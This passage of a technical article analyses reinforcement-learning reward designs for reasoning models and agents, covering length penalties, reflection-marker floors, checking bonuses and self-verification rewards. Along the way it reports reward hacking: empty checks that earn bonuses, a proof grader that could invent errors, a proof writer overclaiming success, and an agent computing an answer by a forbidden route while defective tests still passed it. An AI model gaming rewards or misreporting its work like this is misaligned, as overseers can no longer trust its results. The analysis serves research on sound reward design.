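Here L_i is the number of tokens in response i, and L_min and L_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses in the group. A right answer gets λ, and a wrong answer gets the smaller of λ and 0.5. The outcome reward adds 1 for a right answer.

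Here is a made-up group of four responses:

| Response | Tokens | λ | Length reward | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no check | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.26 |
| Right, with a check | 3,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.63 |
| Wrong, short | 1,500 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.63 |
| Wrong, long | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.26 |

Every right answer scores at least 0.5 more than any wrong one, so training still reinforces the response with a check in this group, though only half as strongly as the one without. Among the wrong answers, the short one scores higher, so the model learns to stop sooner on questions where a longer attempt might have succeeded.

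Checking is penalised more when all four answers are right, because their rewards then differ only by length. If the lengths are evenly spaced, the advantages from shortest to longest are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the lengths run from 1,000 to 1,300 tokens or from 1,000 to 10,000. Training makes the longest answer less likely, even if it is longest because it contains a sound check.

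### What happened to the markers

Deng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with this reward, using GRPO with four responses per question. The questions came from DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 maths problems. Before training, the model got at least one of four attempts right on 74% of the problems and all four right on 47%. They trained only on problems with at least one right attempt, so the model had already got all four right on about 63% of the training questions. On most questions, then, the outcome reward did little to offset the length reward.

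During testing, the trained models could generate up to 16,000 tokens per response. The last row of the table below shows the results of adding a reward for reflection and changing the length reward.

| Training | Average accuracy | Tokens, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 80.39% | 100% |
| Outcome reward only | 81.24% | 102% |
| Outcome and Kimi length reward | 76.88% | 57% |
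| Outcome, revised length reward and reflection term | 82.13% | 72% |

To see how reflection had changed, Deng and colleagues measured the average number of tokens between markers. A larger gap means rarer markers. The test sets run from easy to hard, starting with GSM8K's grade-school problems. Gaokao 2023 consists of translated questions from the Chinese university entrance exam.

| Test set | Gap, original | Gap, length reward | Gap, revised reward and reflection term | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, length reward | Accuracy, revised reward and reflection term |
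|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 105 | 814 | 142 | 91.7% | 86.0% | 92.7% |
| MATH-500 | 108 | 128 | 119 | 92.0% | 88.4% | 92.8% |
| Gaokao 2023 | 91 | 115 | 99 | 81.8% | 72.2% | 81.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 103 | 120 | 106 | 88.1% | 87.8% | 88.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 85 | 99 | 86 | 48.3% | 50.0% | 54.6% |

On GSM8K, the gap between reflection markers grew almost eightfold under the length reward. Dividing the average response length by the gap gives about 13 markers per response before training and one in every two responses afterwards. On the AIME, the gap grew only from 85 to 99 tokens, but responses were also 23% shorter, so the number of markers per response fell by about a third, from roughly 123 to 81. The length reward therefore removed a good deal of reflection even on hard problems, though the remaining text was nearly as dense with it.

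Deng and colleagues attribute the contrast to the outcome reward, which still favours reflection on hard problems because the model needs it to reach the right answer. The way the Kimi reward measures length probably adds to the effect. It scales length by the range of lengths in the group, so a 200-token check lowers the reward by 0.2 if the lengths differ by 1,000 tokens, but only by 0.02 if they differ by 10,000. Easy problems tend to have short responses with a narrow range, so a check on an easy problem is likely to lower the reward more, and it has fewer errors to find.

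The loss of markers does not explain the loss of accuracy very well. Accuracy fell most on the Gaokao questions, by 9.6 points, although the gap there grew only from 91 to 115 tokens. In one GSM8K response that Deng and colleagues print, the trained model uses its 103 thinking tokens only to plan the solution, and makes a mistake in the plan. A check might have caught the mistake, but writing out the working, which the model had also stopped doing, might have prevented it.

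The token limit also affects this comparison. With a limit of 8,000 tokens instead of 16,000, the original model reached the limit more often, and its average accuracy was 75.14%. The model trained with the length reward scored 75.10%, so being brief reduced its accuracy very little.

### A floor under reflection

The reflection term in the last row of the first table penalises responses with too few markers. Deng and colleagues count "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but", and treat several close together as one. They divide the count by the number of tokens to get a density D, and compare it with the density at the 20th percentile of the training data:

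$$R_{\text{reflect}} = \min\left(0,\ \frac{D}{D_{0.2}} - 1\right)$$

The threshold, the 20th percentile, was one marker per 225 tokens, so a 900-token response needs at least four separate markers to avoid a penalty. With two, its density is half the threshold and the penalty term is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. With none, the term is −1, which lowers the reward as much as a wrong answer does. With four or more, the term is zero.

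The term sets a minimum density of reflection markers. Unlike a bonus for every marker, it gives a response above the threshold no extra reward for adding another, and the length reward falls if the addition makes the response longer. The model can still reflect less overall, because a shorter response needs fewer markers to reach the same density. GSM8K responses went from about 13 markers to about six as they became shorter, and most of them could still have stayed above the threshold.

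Deng and colleagues tried three floor settings with the original Kimi length reward, and responses shortened less as the floor rose. Responses ended up at 80% of their original length with the floor at the 10th percentile, 84% at the 20th and 97% at the 40th. At the highest setting, GSM8K responses were 8% longer than before training. Average accuracy varied by less than a point among the settings. They conclude that the term works by discouraging responses with no reflection, and that asking for more reflection than that adds little.

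Requiring a minimum number of marker words does not ensure that a model checks its work. The padded response about prime numbers would get no penalty, while the one that regroups the sum would get −1 because it contains none of the four words. The term suits a model that already writes "wait" when it checks, as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often does, but the formula does not require the model to keep using the word that way.

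Deng and colleagues also revised the length reward, giving wrong answers zero instead of up to 0.5. In the made-up group of four, the two wrong responses would then both have an advantage of −0.98, and the model would no longer learn to fail briefly. Because the main comparison includes both changes, it can't show which one helped. An ablation, which tests the changes separately, gives a fairly clear answer:

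| Length reward | Without reflection term | With reflection term |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | 76.88% accuracy, 57% of tokens | 81.64% accuracy, 84% of tokens |
| Revised | 77.38% accuracy, 51% of tokens | 82.13% accuracy, 72% of tokens |

The reflection term adds almost 5 points of accuracy with either length reward. The revision adds only about half a point and mainly makes responses shorter.

It is harder to tell whether accuracy recovered because the model reflected more or because it wrote more of everything. The reflection term lengthened responses by 21 to 27% of their original length. In the run with only the Kimi length reward, accuracy began to fall after about 1,000 updates, when responses dropped below 70% of their original length. The best run ended with responses at 72% of their original length. The reflection term may have helped partly by stopping the compression before the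 model cut working it needed.

All these figures come from one distilled model with 7 billion parameters. Deng and colleagues also report tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but without the reflection term.

### Removing text after the answer

*REA-RL* also includes a more selective way of shortening responses, which gives better evidence that the choice of text matters. A second model finds the first place where each response states an answer and cuts off the reasoning there. The model in training then writes a final answer from what is left, and the update uses both the full and shortened versions. Deng and colleagues discard the shortened version if its answer is wrong, so the comparison penalises the later text only when the model can answer correctly without it.

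Suppose the full response has an advantage of 0.2 and the cut version an advantage of 1. Averaged across the two versions, the working they share is reinforced with a weight of 0.6, while the deleted text is reinforced with a weight of 0.2. An ordinary length reward would have reinforced the working and the deleted text equally.

Adding this procedure to the Kimi length reward shortened responses further, from 57% to 52% of their original length. Average accuracy still rose from 76.9% to 79.5%, and the gap between markers on GSM8K fell from 814 tokens to 195. Extra length complicates the result for the reflection term, but it can't explain this result. The extra training data can't explain it either, since sampling eight ordinary responses per question instead of four did not raise accuracy under the length reward.

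Kang and colleagues found that most of the text after a first answer confirms that answer. Here, penalising only that later text left more markers in place than penalising all text, perhaps because the model could write less without giving up the reflection it did before reaching an answer. The procedure also left some later reflection untouched, because it could remove at most half of a response and the second model sometimes missed the first answer.

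### Penalising only right answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give every wrong answer zero and reduce the reward for a right answer according to its length:

$$R = 1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \mu}{s}\right)$$

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of right answers to the same question, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The developers choose α. If α is 0.2, a right answer of average length earns 0.9, one that is a standard deviation longer earns about 0.85, and no right answer earns less than 0.8. A check that turns a wrong answer into a right one therefore always raises the reward, however long the check is.

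Two distilled DeepSeek models were trained for 100 rounds with a length penalty, whose strength is set by α. With α at 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to MATH problems shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1%. Most of the shortening was on easy problems, as in *REA-RL*. Compared with training without a penalty, an α of 0.2 reduced token use by 77% on GSM8K and 22% on the AIME.

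Arora and Zanette describe this as the model learning to stop once it has found the answer. Asked for 1 + 1, the original 7-billion-parameter model wrote more than a page, while a trained one answered within a few tokens. But their main results cover only accuracy and length, so they don't show whether the trained models cut checks, working or repetition. Deng and colleagues tested Arora and Zanette's published 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 90.5% on GSM8K using 40% as many tokens as the original. It lost much less accuracy than under the Kimi reward, but its responses were somewhat longer.

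GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo the choice of a mild penalty. If all the answers to a question are right and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest response then has an advantage of

$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

for any α. A penalty of 0.05 pushes as hard as one of 0.4 on such questions. Arora and Zanette left the division out, and when they put it back, length and accuracy both fell sharply. Deng and colleagues kept it, which may be one reason why their length reward removed so much reflection on easy problems.

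Even without the division, a long right answer to an easy question has a negative advantage, because it scores lower than the others. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a method, DRPO, that avoids this by weighting right answers only against each other. Shorter ones get more weight, but the training signal for every right answer stays positive.

Penalising only right answers can also fail if the penalty is too large. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, record the shortest right answer that the model has found to each question. A later right answer earns 1 if it is no more than 10% longer than the record and a reduced reward if it is longer. A wrong answer earns nothing. They tried four values of the reduced reward on a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters:

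| Reward for a long right answer | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.0% | 4,636 | 27.9% | 12,019 |
| 0.7 | 84.8% | 2,343 | 35.8% | 7,557 |
| 0.5 | 82.2% | 1,417 | 28.8% | 5,350 |
| 0.3 | 70.4% | 651 | 16.9% | 2,781 |
| 0 | 43.6% | 314 | 7.9% | 1,510 |

When long right answers earned zero reward, no more than wrong ones, the model learned to give short answers that were mostly wrong. Accuracy collapsed on both the AIME and the easier set. The outcome reward can protect reasoning on hard problems only if long right answers still earn more than wrong ones. When they earned 0.5, the model cut about 70% of the tokens on MATH-500 without losing accuracy, but these figures don't show how much checking remained. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that earlier work found penalties more stable when applied only to right answers,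 though the mechanism remained an open question.

### Exploratory words and the clip

Some loss of reflection may come from the training algorithm rather than the penalty. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used about the simplest length penalty possible, which gives zero reward to any response over a fixed limit, such as 4,000 tokens. Their training algorithm also used clipping, which drops a token from the update if its probability has already moved too far in that round. They found that clipping dropped only about 1% of tokens, but many of these were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively".

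Suppose the clip stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 1% reaches that limit at 1.2%, but one with a probability of 90% can never reach it, because even certainty would be a rise of only 11%. The clip therefore limits the reinforcement of unlikely words, and a word that begins a change of direction is often unlikely where it appears. A response may succeed because the model wrote "Wait" and found an error, yet "Wait" may get less reinforcement than the routine words around it.

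Liu, Dong and colleagues raised the upper limit so that more of these words stayed in the update. They also calculated the standard deviation over the whole batch instead of within each group, and dropped questions where every response earned the same reward. With all three changes, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave responses over 70% shorter and recovered the accuracy it had lost under simpler training. They conclude that the training algorithm matters more than the design of the penalty, which fits Arora and Zanette's experience with the standard deviation.

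The result suggests that the length penalty may not explain every drop in the use of "wait". But a list of clipped words doesn't measure checking. Keeping those words in the update lets the model learn to use them more or less often, depending on which responses succeed.

### Rewards that use more than length

A penalty on length alone can't distinguish a response without padding from one without reasoning. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards on different kinds of answer to 200 maths questions. With Arora and Zanette's reward at full strength, a concise right answer of about 144 tokens had an average advantage of 0.81, while a five-token right answer with no reasoning had 1.25.

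Their own reward depends on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model. It compares the perplexity of a response a when the model sees the question q with its perplexity when the model does not:

$$R_{\text{SA}} = \frac{\text{ppl}(a) - \text{ppl}(a \mid q)}{\text{ppl}(a)}$$

If a response has a perplexity of 4 on its own and 2 with the question, the reward is 0.5. Text that draws new information from the question scores well because the question makes it much easier to predict, while text that repeats earlier parts of the response scores badly because the model could predict it with or without the question. On the same comparison, the concise right answer had an advantage of 1.15, a redundant one had 1.00, and the five-token answer had −0.04.

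Han and colleagues report that adding this term to PPO and GRPO made answers 30% shorter and 4% more accurate across four small models and seven benchmarks. The results vary with the algorithm. On maths problems with GRPO, three of the models gave answers 13% to 21% shorter and scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher than when trained without the term. With PPO, two of the four gave shorter but slightly less accurate answers.

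They also claim that the reward preserves advanced reasoning behaviours. The comparison of answer types supports part of this claim, since it shows that skipping the reasoning doesn't increase the reward. But the reward may preserve checks less well than other reasoning. A check that regroups a sum reuses numbers already in the response, so the question does little to help the model predict them. By the formula, such a check should lower the average score for much the same reason as padding does.

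Another approach is to change the sign of the length term as the model improves. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, call theirs Thickening-to-Thinning. It uses the share p of attempts at a question that are right, and a length score s from 0 for a short response to 1 for a long one:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha\,s\,p & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \alpha\,s\,(1-p) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

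The developers choose an α below 0.5, which keeps every right answer ahead of every wrong one. With α at 0.2 and eight attempts, the rewards are:

| Attempts that are right | Short right answer | Long right answer | Long wrong answer | Short wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.175 | 0 |
| 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.825 | 0.025 | 0 |

If length and correctness are unrelated for a question, the average effect of the length score on the reward is

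$$p(-\alpha p) + (1-p)\,\alpha(1-p) = \alpha(1-2p)$$

This is positive when the model is right less than half the time and negative when it is right more often. Training should therefore lengthen responses to a hard question at first, then shorten them once the model usually answers it correctly. It would put little pressure against checking while the model makes many errors, and more once errors are few.

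Lin and colleagues trained five models and found the clearest gains in Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is right. For Qwen3-14B on the 2025 AIME, it rose from 51.5% under ordinary GRPO to 57.9%. Single-attempt accuracy changed less, and for a distilled DeepSeek model on MATH-500 it was 66.9%, two points below ordinary GRPO. A higher Pass@64 suggests that the model tries a wider range of approaches, but it is weak evidence of checking, because a question counts as solved even if the model could not have told which of the 64 answers was right. When all eight training attempts at a question fail, their rewards differ only by length, so a long attempt that repeats itself earns as much as an equally long one that tests its steps.

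## What happens when the visible signs of checking are rewarded?

Deng and colleagues' floor on markers penalised only responses that had too few. A more direct design gives a bonus whenever a program detects a sign of checking, such as a word, a tag or a call to a tool. *MetaResearcher* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for agents that search the web, and would give part of the reward for reasoning that explicitly recognises an error and backtracks. Its experiments are still planned. RLVMR (2025), a method for training agents on long tasks, rewards steps tagged as planning, exploration or reflection. The model adds these tags itself, so a program needs further evidence to tell whether the model reflected in a step tagged as reflection.

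The easiest way to earn such a bonus is often an empty check. If developers reward the phrase "double-check", the padded response to the question about primes gets the full bonus. Regrouping the sum as well would not increase the bonus, so the model has no incentive from it to do the actual check.

Only the outcome reward favours a real check over an empty one, and often only slightly. In the constructed example of 1,000 questions, checking raised accuracy from 80% to 81.2%, which adds 0.012 to the average reward per response. If a real check takes 1,000 tokens and an empty one takes 20, a length penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens subtracts 0.02 for the real check and 0.0004 for the empty one, so the empty check gets a higher reward on average.

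### Rewarding terminal agents for a last look

The main experiment on rewarding signs of checking is in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026). A terminal agent is a language model that works on a computer by typing commands. In each turn it writes some reasoning and one command, then sees the output. It ends the attempt by declaring it is done. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 78,000 recorded attempts, then trained it further using GRPO, with eight attempts per task. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the result passed every test and 0 otherwise. They call their full training recipe RIVER.

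To decide which behaviours to reward, they used simple rules to detect 12 behaviours and measured how well each one predicted success. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task scores higher on a feature than a randomly chosen unsolved one, so 0.5 is chance. The two best predictors were checking before declaring the task done (AUC 0.632) and repeating similar commands, which was associated with failure (AUC 0.631). For a yes-or-no feature, an AUC of 0.632 means that the feature's rate is about 26 percentage points higher in solved tasks than in unsolved ones.

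They then trained one agent with a bonus for checking and another with a penalty for repetition. In both cases, they added a term s to the advantage of the tokens in the relevant turns:

$$\tilde{A}_{i,t} = A_i + s_{i,t}$$

Here A_i is the ordinary GRPO advantage of attempt i, and t is the position of a token. Unlike a bonus added to the reward, this term applies only to the turns that triggered it, so padding elsewhere in the attempt gets no extra reinforcement. It is also added after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a step that can make a small reward bonus count as much as a large one. If all eight attempts at a task fail, though, the term is the only signal in that group, so the agent learns to check from attempts in which checking didn't help.

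The repetition penalty was 0.05 per token, capped at 0.15 for each attempt. It applied when the command and its output each shared more than 80% of their distinct tokens with those of an earlier turn. Rerunning a test after a repair was therefore not penalized if the output changed enough.

Both terms changed the behaviour they targeted. The share of attempts with a check rose, although Yao and colleagues show by how much only in a chart. On four sets of terminal tasks, the repetition penalty noticeably improved the average score, while the bonus for checking brought no gain. Yao and colleagues conclude that checking is correlated with success but does not directly cause it, and they kept only the repetition penalty. The final agent averaged 19.4 out of 100, up from 12.5 before reinforcement learning, but the entire rise can't be attributed to the penalty because most of the training signal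 was the outcome reward.

An extra check takes an extra turn, with its own reasoning, unless it replaces another command. The bonus may therefore have lengthened the attempts for no benefit, but Yao and colleagues do not report response length for these runs.

### Does checking cause success?

Yao and colleagues' conclusion is plausible. An agent that has solved an easy task has turns left to check its work, while one that is stuck may never get to check. Success, or an easy task, could therefore lead to checking, rather than checking leading to success.

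The feature's definition probably also creates some of the correlation. An agent that runs out of turns or time never declares the task done, so its attempt counts both as having no check before finishing and as a failure. In a made-up set of 100 attempts, suppose 20 never finish. Of the 80 that do, 60 include a check and 20 don't, and a quarter of each group succeed. Checking makes no difference among the attempts that finish, yet 75% of all successes include a check, compared with 56% of all failures. The unfinished attempts alone therefore produce an AUC of 0.59. Yao and colleagues also had a feature for finishing too soon, either straight after an error or without a check. Unfinished attempts can't count as finishing too soon, and this feature predicted success hardly better than chance (AUC 0.507).

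A weak correlation is a reason to doubt that these checks help, but it doesn't show that checking in general is useless. The detector looks for a read-only command among the last three commands the agent runs before declaring itself done. Read-only commands include `ls` (lists files), `cat` (prints a file) and `grep` (searches for text). An agent can satisfy the rule by listing a folder, even if the files in it are wrong. Running the finished program or a set of tests doesn't seem to qualify, because these commands do more than read. An agent that replaced a test run with `ls` could therefore earn the bonus while checking its work less well.

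The size of the bonus is a less likely explanation for the null result. Yao and colleagues don't report the size, but the bonus was large enough to make the agent check more often. A larger bonus would probably have produced more of the same commands, and could have competed with the outcome reward. When one attempt in eight succeeds, each failed attempt has an advantage of about −0.38, so a bonus above 0.38 would reinforce a checking turn even in a failed attempt.

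The tasks could have hidden a benefit. The agent scored about 19, so it had many failures to repair, but an 8-billion-parameter model may often be unable to fix the faults it finds. The final agent's average score also had a standard deviation of 1.2 points over three seeds, so a one-point gain would have been hard to detect.

Flawed training tasks may also have weakened the reward for real checks. Yao and colleagues drew their tasks from a public collection and discarded more than 60% of it as defective, most often because the tests would pass work that didn't solve the task. In one defective task, the agent had to repair a C++ program. It ran the program, saw it time out, and computed the answer with a separate Python script, which the instructions forbade. The tests gave full reward because they found a program file and a correct answer, so fixing the fault that the agent's check had revealed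 would have earned nothing more. Some such tasks probably survived the filter. When a second model reviewed 15 tasks that the filter's model had judged sound, it judged only six of them sound.

The experiment therefore shows that running more read-only commands at the end of an attempt did not make this agent more successful. To find out whether checks cause success, researchers could hide or alter the output of the agent's checks. If the agent succeeded just as often, the checks were not contributing to its success. Researchers could also give the same bonus for running tests instead of for reading files.

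### Paying for reflection that improves the answer

Making the bonus depend on how a check affects the answer can discourage empty checks. *SRPO* (Wan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) trains vision-language models to write a first solution, a reflection and a second solution. Because the answer grader can mark both solutions, the reward can depend on whether the reflection helped.

The first solution earns 0.5 if it is right, and correct tags around the reasoning earn another 0.5. Tags around the reflection earn 0.25. The reflection then earns 0.5 if it corrects a wrong answer, 0.25 if it keeps a right one, nothing if a wrong answer stays wrong, and −0.25 if it spoils a right one. Leaving aside a small term for length, a response with all its tags in place earns:

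| First solution | Second solution | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.5 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.25 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.75 |

The model can't increase its reward by making a deliberate mistake and then correcting it, because two right solutions earn the most. Without the 0.5 for a right first solution, a staged correction would earn 0.25 more than two right solutions. The third row is less satisfactory, since a response that starts right and ends wrong earns more than one that is wrong throughout.

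An empty reflection still earns most of the available reward. It never changes the answer, so it earns 0.25 for its tags and another 0.25 whenever the first solution was right. A real reflection earns more on average, by half the net gain in accuracy from checking. That gain is the right thing to reward, but the difference in reward is small. In the constructed example, where accuracy is 80% before checking and 81.2% after, an empty reflection earns 0.45 on average and a real one earns 0.456. Once every response has the tags, the 0.25 no longer distinguishes between responses, so more of the update depends on the answers.

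The length term pays up to 0.1 for being close to a target:

$$0.1\left(\exp\left(-\frac{|L - T_{\text{target}}|}{T_{\max} - T_{\text{target}}}\right)\right)^2$$

L is the length of the full response. The target is twice the length of the original response, and T_max is 2.5 times that length. A response at the target earns the full 0.1, and one that misses it by half the original length in either direction earns about 0.014. Wan and colleagues intend the term to encourage brevity, but it lowers the reward for a short reflection as much as for a long one. A model that found nothing wrong and ended its reflection after a sentence would lose nearly all of the 0.1.

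Wan and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples containing reflections written by a stronger model. They then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over five sets of problems.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44.4% |
| GRPO | 49.8% |
| GRPO with two blocks of thinking | 50.3% |
| Full SRPO | 53.5% |
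| SRPO without the reward for the effect on the answer | 52.0% |
| SRPO without the length term | 53.1% |
| SRPO without the fine-tuning on reflections | 51.2% |

Making the bonus depend on the answer added 1.5 points. The length term added 0.4, though the model did slightly better without it on one of the five sets. Full SRPO beat GRPO by 3.7 points, but part of that gain must come from the stronger model's examples. Without those examples, the model trained with reflection rewards still beat GRPO by 1.4 points.

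The run with two blocks of thinking helps to separate the effect of reflection from that of extra text. The model thought twice before answering and was rewarded based on how the two answers compared, but it did not write an explicit reflection. It gained only half a point over GRPO. SRPO without the fine-tuning, the fairest comparison, scored 0.9 points higher than the two-block run. This suggests that reflection itself helps slightly, although Wan and colleagues report single scores with no measure of variation between runs.

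SRPO's responses were consistently longer than GRPO's during training, as expected, because the format adds a reflection and a second solution and the length term favours doubling the original response. The ablations report accuracy but not how often reflections fixed or spoiled answers, so the 1.5 points could come from better reflections or from better first solutions, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments. Rewarding a correct second solution also strengthens the incentive to get the first one right.

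### Checks that obtain new evidence

When a model reflects, it usually works from what it has already written. An agent can run a program, open a saved file or search for a source, and so learn something it could not have worked out from its own text. But an agent can also run a check that would give the same result whether or not its work is right.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that an agent solves 19% of its tasks, and that the expected file is present in 95% of its solved attempts and 90% of its failed ones. Finding the file with `ls` then raises the probability of success only from 19% to about 20%. Passing a test that 95% of solved attempts and 30% of failed ones pass would raise it to about 43%. Yao and colleagues' detector would reward the `ls` check but probably not the test. Their repetition penalty depends on the output as well as the command, so it discourages turns that bring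 little new information. That may be partly why it worked better.

Agents often collect less evidence than they need. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes agents that stop too early and guess. Yao and colleagues saw something similar in earlier experiments that gave partial credit for passing some of the tests. Responses became shorter, and the agent tended to declare a task done after completing only part of it.

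*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to decide when more evidence is worth gathering. The model judges another agent's work, so the experiment differs from rewarding a model for correct verdicts on its own work. The other agent has tried to complete a task in a desktop program, such as adding notes to every slide in a presentation. The judge sees a list of the agent's actions and the latest screenshots. It can give a verdict at once or send a separate model, the probe, to inspect the program. The probe isn't trained further, so any improvement comes from the judge's choice of what to check and when to stop.

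The judge's reward depends on its verdict and on whether it used the probe:

| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |

If the judge reaches no usable verdict, it gets −1. Using the probe costs 0.3 when the verdict is right and saves 0.4 when it is wrong. Suppose the judge would be right with probability a from the screenshots alone and with probability b after using the probe, and that it always reaches a verdict. The average reward is 1.7a − 0.7 without the probe and b − 0.3 with it, so using the probe pays when

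$$b > 1.7a - 0.4$$

If the judge would be right 70% of the time without the probe, the probe has to raise this above 79% to be worth using. Above about 82%, even a perfect probe isn't worth using, so the reward discourages routine checks when the judge is already likely to be right. But there is a loophole when the judge would be right less than about 57% of the time. Using the probe then increases the expected reward even if it finds nothing, because it reduces the penalty for a wrong verdict.

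Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks where a program can check whether the agent succeeded. The judge agreed with that program 73.7% of the time before training, 79.4% after imitating a stronger model, and 82.0% after reinforcement learning. Without the probe, the trained judge's agreement fell to 74.1%. The new evidence from the probe therefore accounts for much of the judge's accuracy, although some of the drop may come from cases where the judge remained uncertain and gave no verdict. Most of the gain came from the first use of the probe.

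The trained judge also used the probe more selectively. On OSWorld it needed 57% fewer probe tokens than GPT-5.4, a much larger model that was given two examples but not trained for the task. To check whether every slide had notes, GPT-5.4 asked the probe to compare all the slides and reached no conclusion, while the trained judge had it look for one slide without notes and stopped when it found one. In 33 cases where the screenshots lacked the decisive evidence, 61.9% of the probe's actions under the trained judge sought relevant evidence, compared with 47.6% under GPT-5.4. Aimless scrolling and waiting made up 5.5% of actions under the trained judge and 16.2% under GPT-5.4.

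These savings count only the probe's tokens, so they don't show whether the judge's own reasoning became longer or shorter. Wang and colleagues also report no run that rewarded correct verdicts regardless of whether the judge used the probe. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from rewarding accuracy and how much from the differences between the reward's two columns.

A better judge can supply the reward for training other agents. Wang and colleagues used theirs to train an agent on OSWorld, and the share of 280 tasks it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.9% to 47.1%. With the untrained judge, the share rose to 45.7%, so training the judge added about four solved tasks. The trained judge also used the probe less often during the agent's training, in 4.3% of attempts compared with 5.7%, and mistakenly rejected fewer successful attempts.

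## Can a reward pay for accurate checking instead?

A bonus for phrases such as "double-check" rewards sound and empty checks equally. Developers can instead ask the model for an explicit verdict on whether its own answer is right, and reward the verdict for matching the truth. Suppose the padded response to the question about primes ends with "My answer is right". That verdict earns the reward if the total was 77, and nothing if a slip had made it 67. A model that regrouped the sum after such a slip would get a second total that disagreed with the first, so it could earn the reward in both cases.

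A model can also give accurate verdicts without checking anything. If 80% of its answers are right, it can say "right" every time and be accurate 80% of the time. Suppose its checks catch 10% of wrong answers and wrongly reject 1% of right ones, the rates at which checks repaired and spoiled answers in the constructed example of 1,000 questions. Verdicts based on these checks are only 1.2 percentage points more accurate than always saying "right". The difference rises to 4.5 points if developers ask for verdicts on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which gives the model a much stronger incentive to check. The model is also rewarded for detecting errors it can't repair.

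Responses can still grow longer under such a reward, because training will lengthen the checks if longer checks lead to more accurate verdicts. But text that improves neither the verdict nor the answer adds no reward, so it becomes more common only if it tends to appear in the same responses as text that improves one of them.

### Proofs that come with an assessment

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a reward of this kind to train a model to write mathematical proofs. A program can't mark a proof by looking up a final answer, so they trained a language model to grade proofs. They call this model a verifier, but "proof grader" is a clearer name. It describes any faults it finds and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fatally flawed.

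The proof grader learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs, provided it used the right format. If a proof had a fatal gap in step 3, the grader could still earn the full reward by inventing an error in step 5 and giving a score of 0, because nothing tested whether the error existed.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with an analysis grader, another model trained on experts' scores. It rates whether the faults in the proof grader's analysis are real and justify the score. When the researchers multiplied the proof grader's reward by this rating, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the analysis grader also measured the improvement, so some of the rise may reflect analyses that get higher ratings without being more truthful.

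The proof writer needed similar training. When it wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it tended to claim success even where the proof grader easily found flaws. Its reward was

$$R = F\,\bigl(0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,q\bigr)$$

Here F is 1 if the response has the right format and 0 otherwise, s is the proof grader's score, s′ is the score the writer gives itself, and q is the quality of the writer's analysis. If q is 1, the rewards are:

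| Proof grader's score | Writer claims 1 | Writer claims 0.5 | Writer claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A writer with a worthless proof gets a higher reward for rating it worthless than for rating it correct. Writing a bad proof on purpose and rating it accurately gets only 0.24, while a good proof gets 0.76 even if the writer rates it worthless. The largest gain comes from finding and repairing a fatal fault, which raises the reward from 0.24 to 1.

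The formula gives the writer little reason to express doubt. Suppose a proof must be either perfect or worthless, and the writer is 60% sure that it is perfect. Claiming 1 earns an average of 0.144 from the verdict term, while claiming 0.5 earns 0.12, so the writer earns more by sounding certain. The formula does give the writer a reason to check, because settling the question would raise the verdict term to 0.24.

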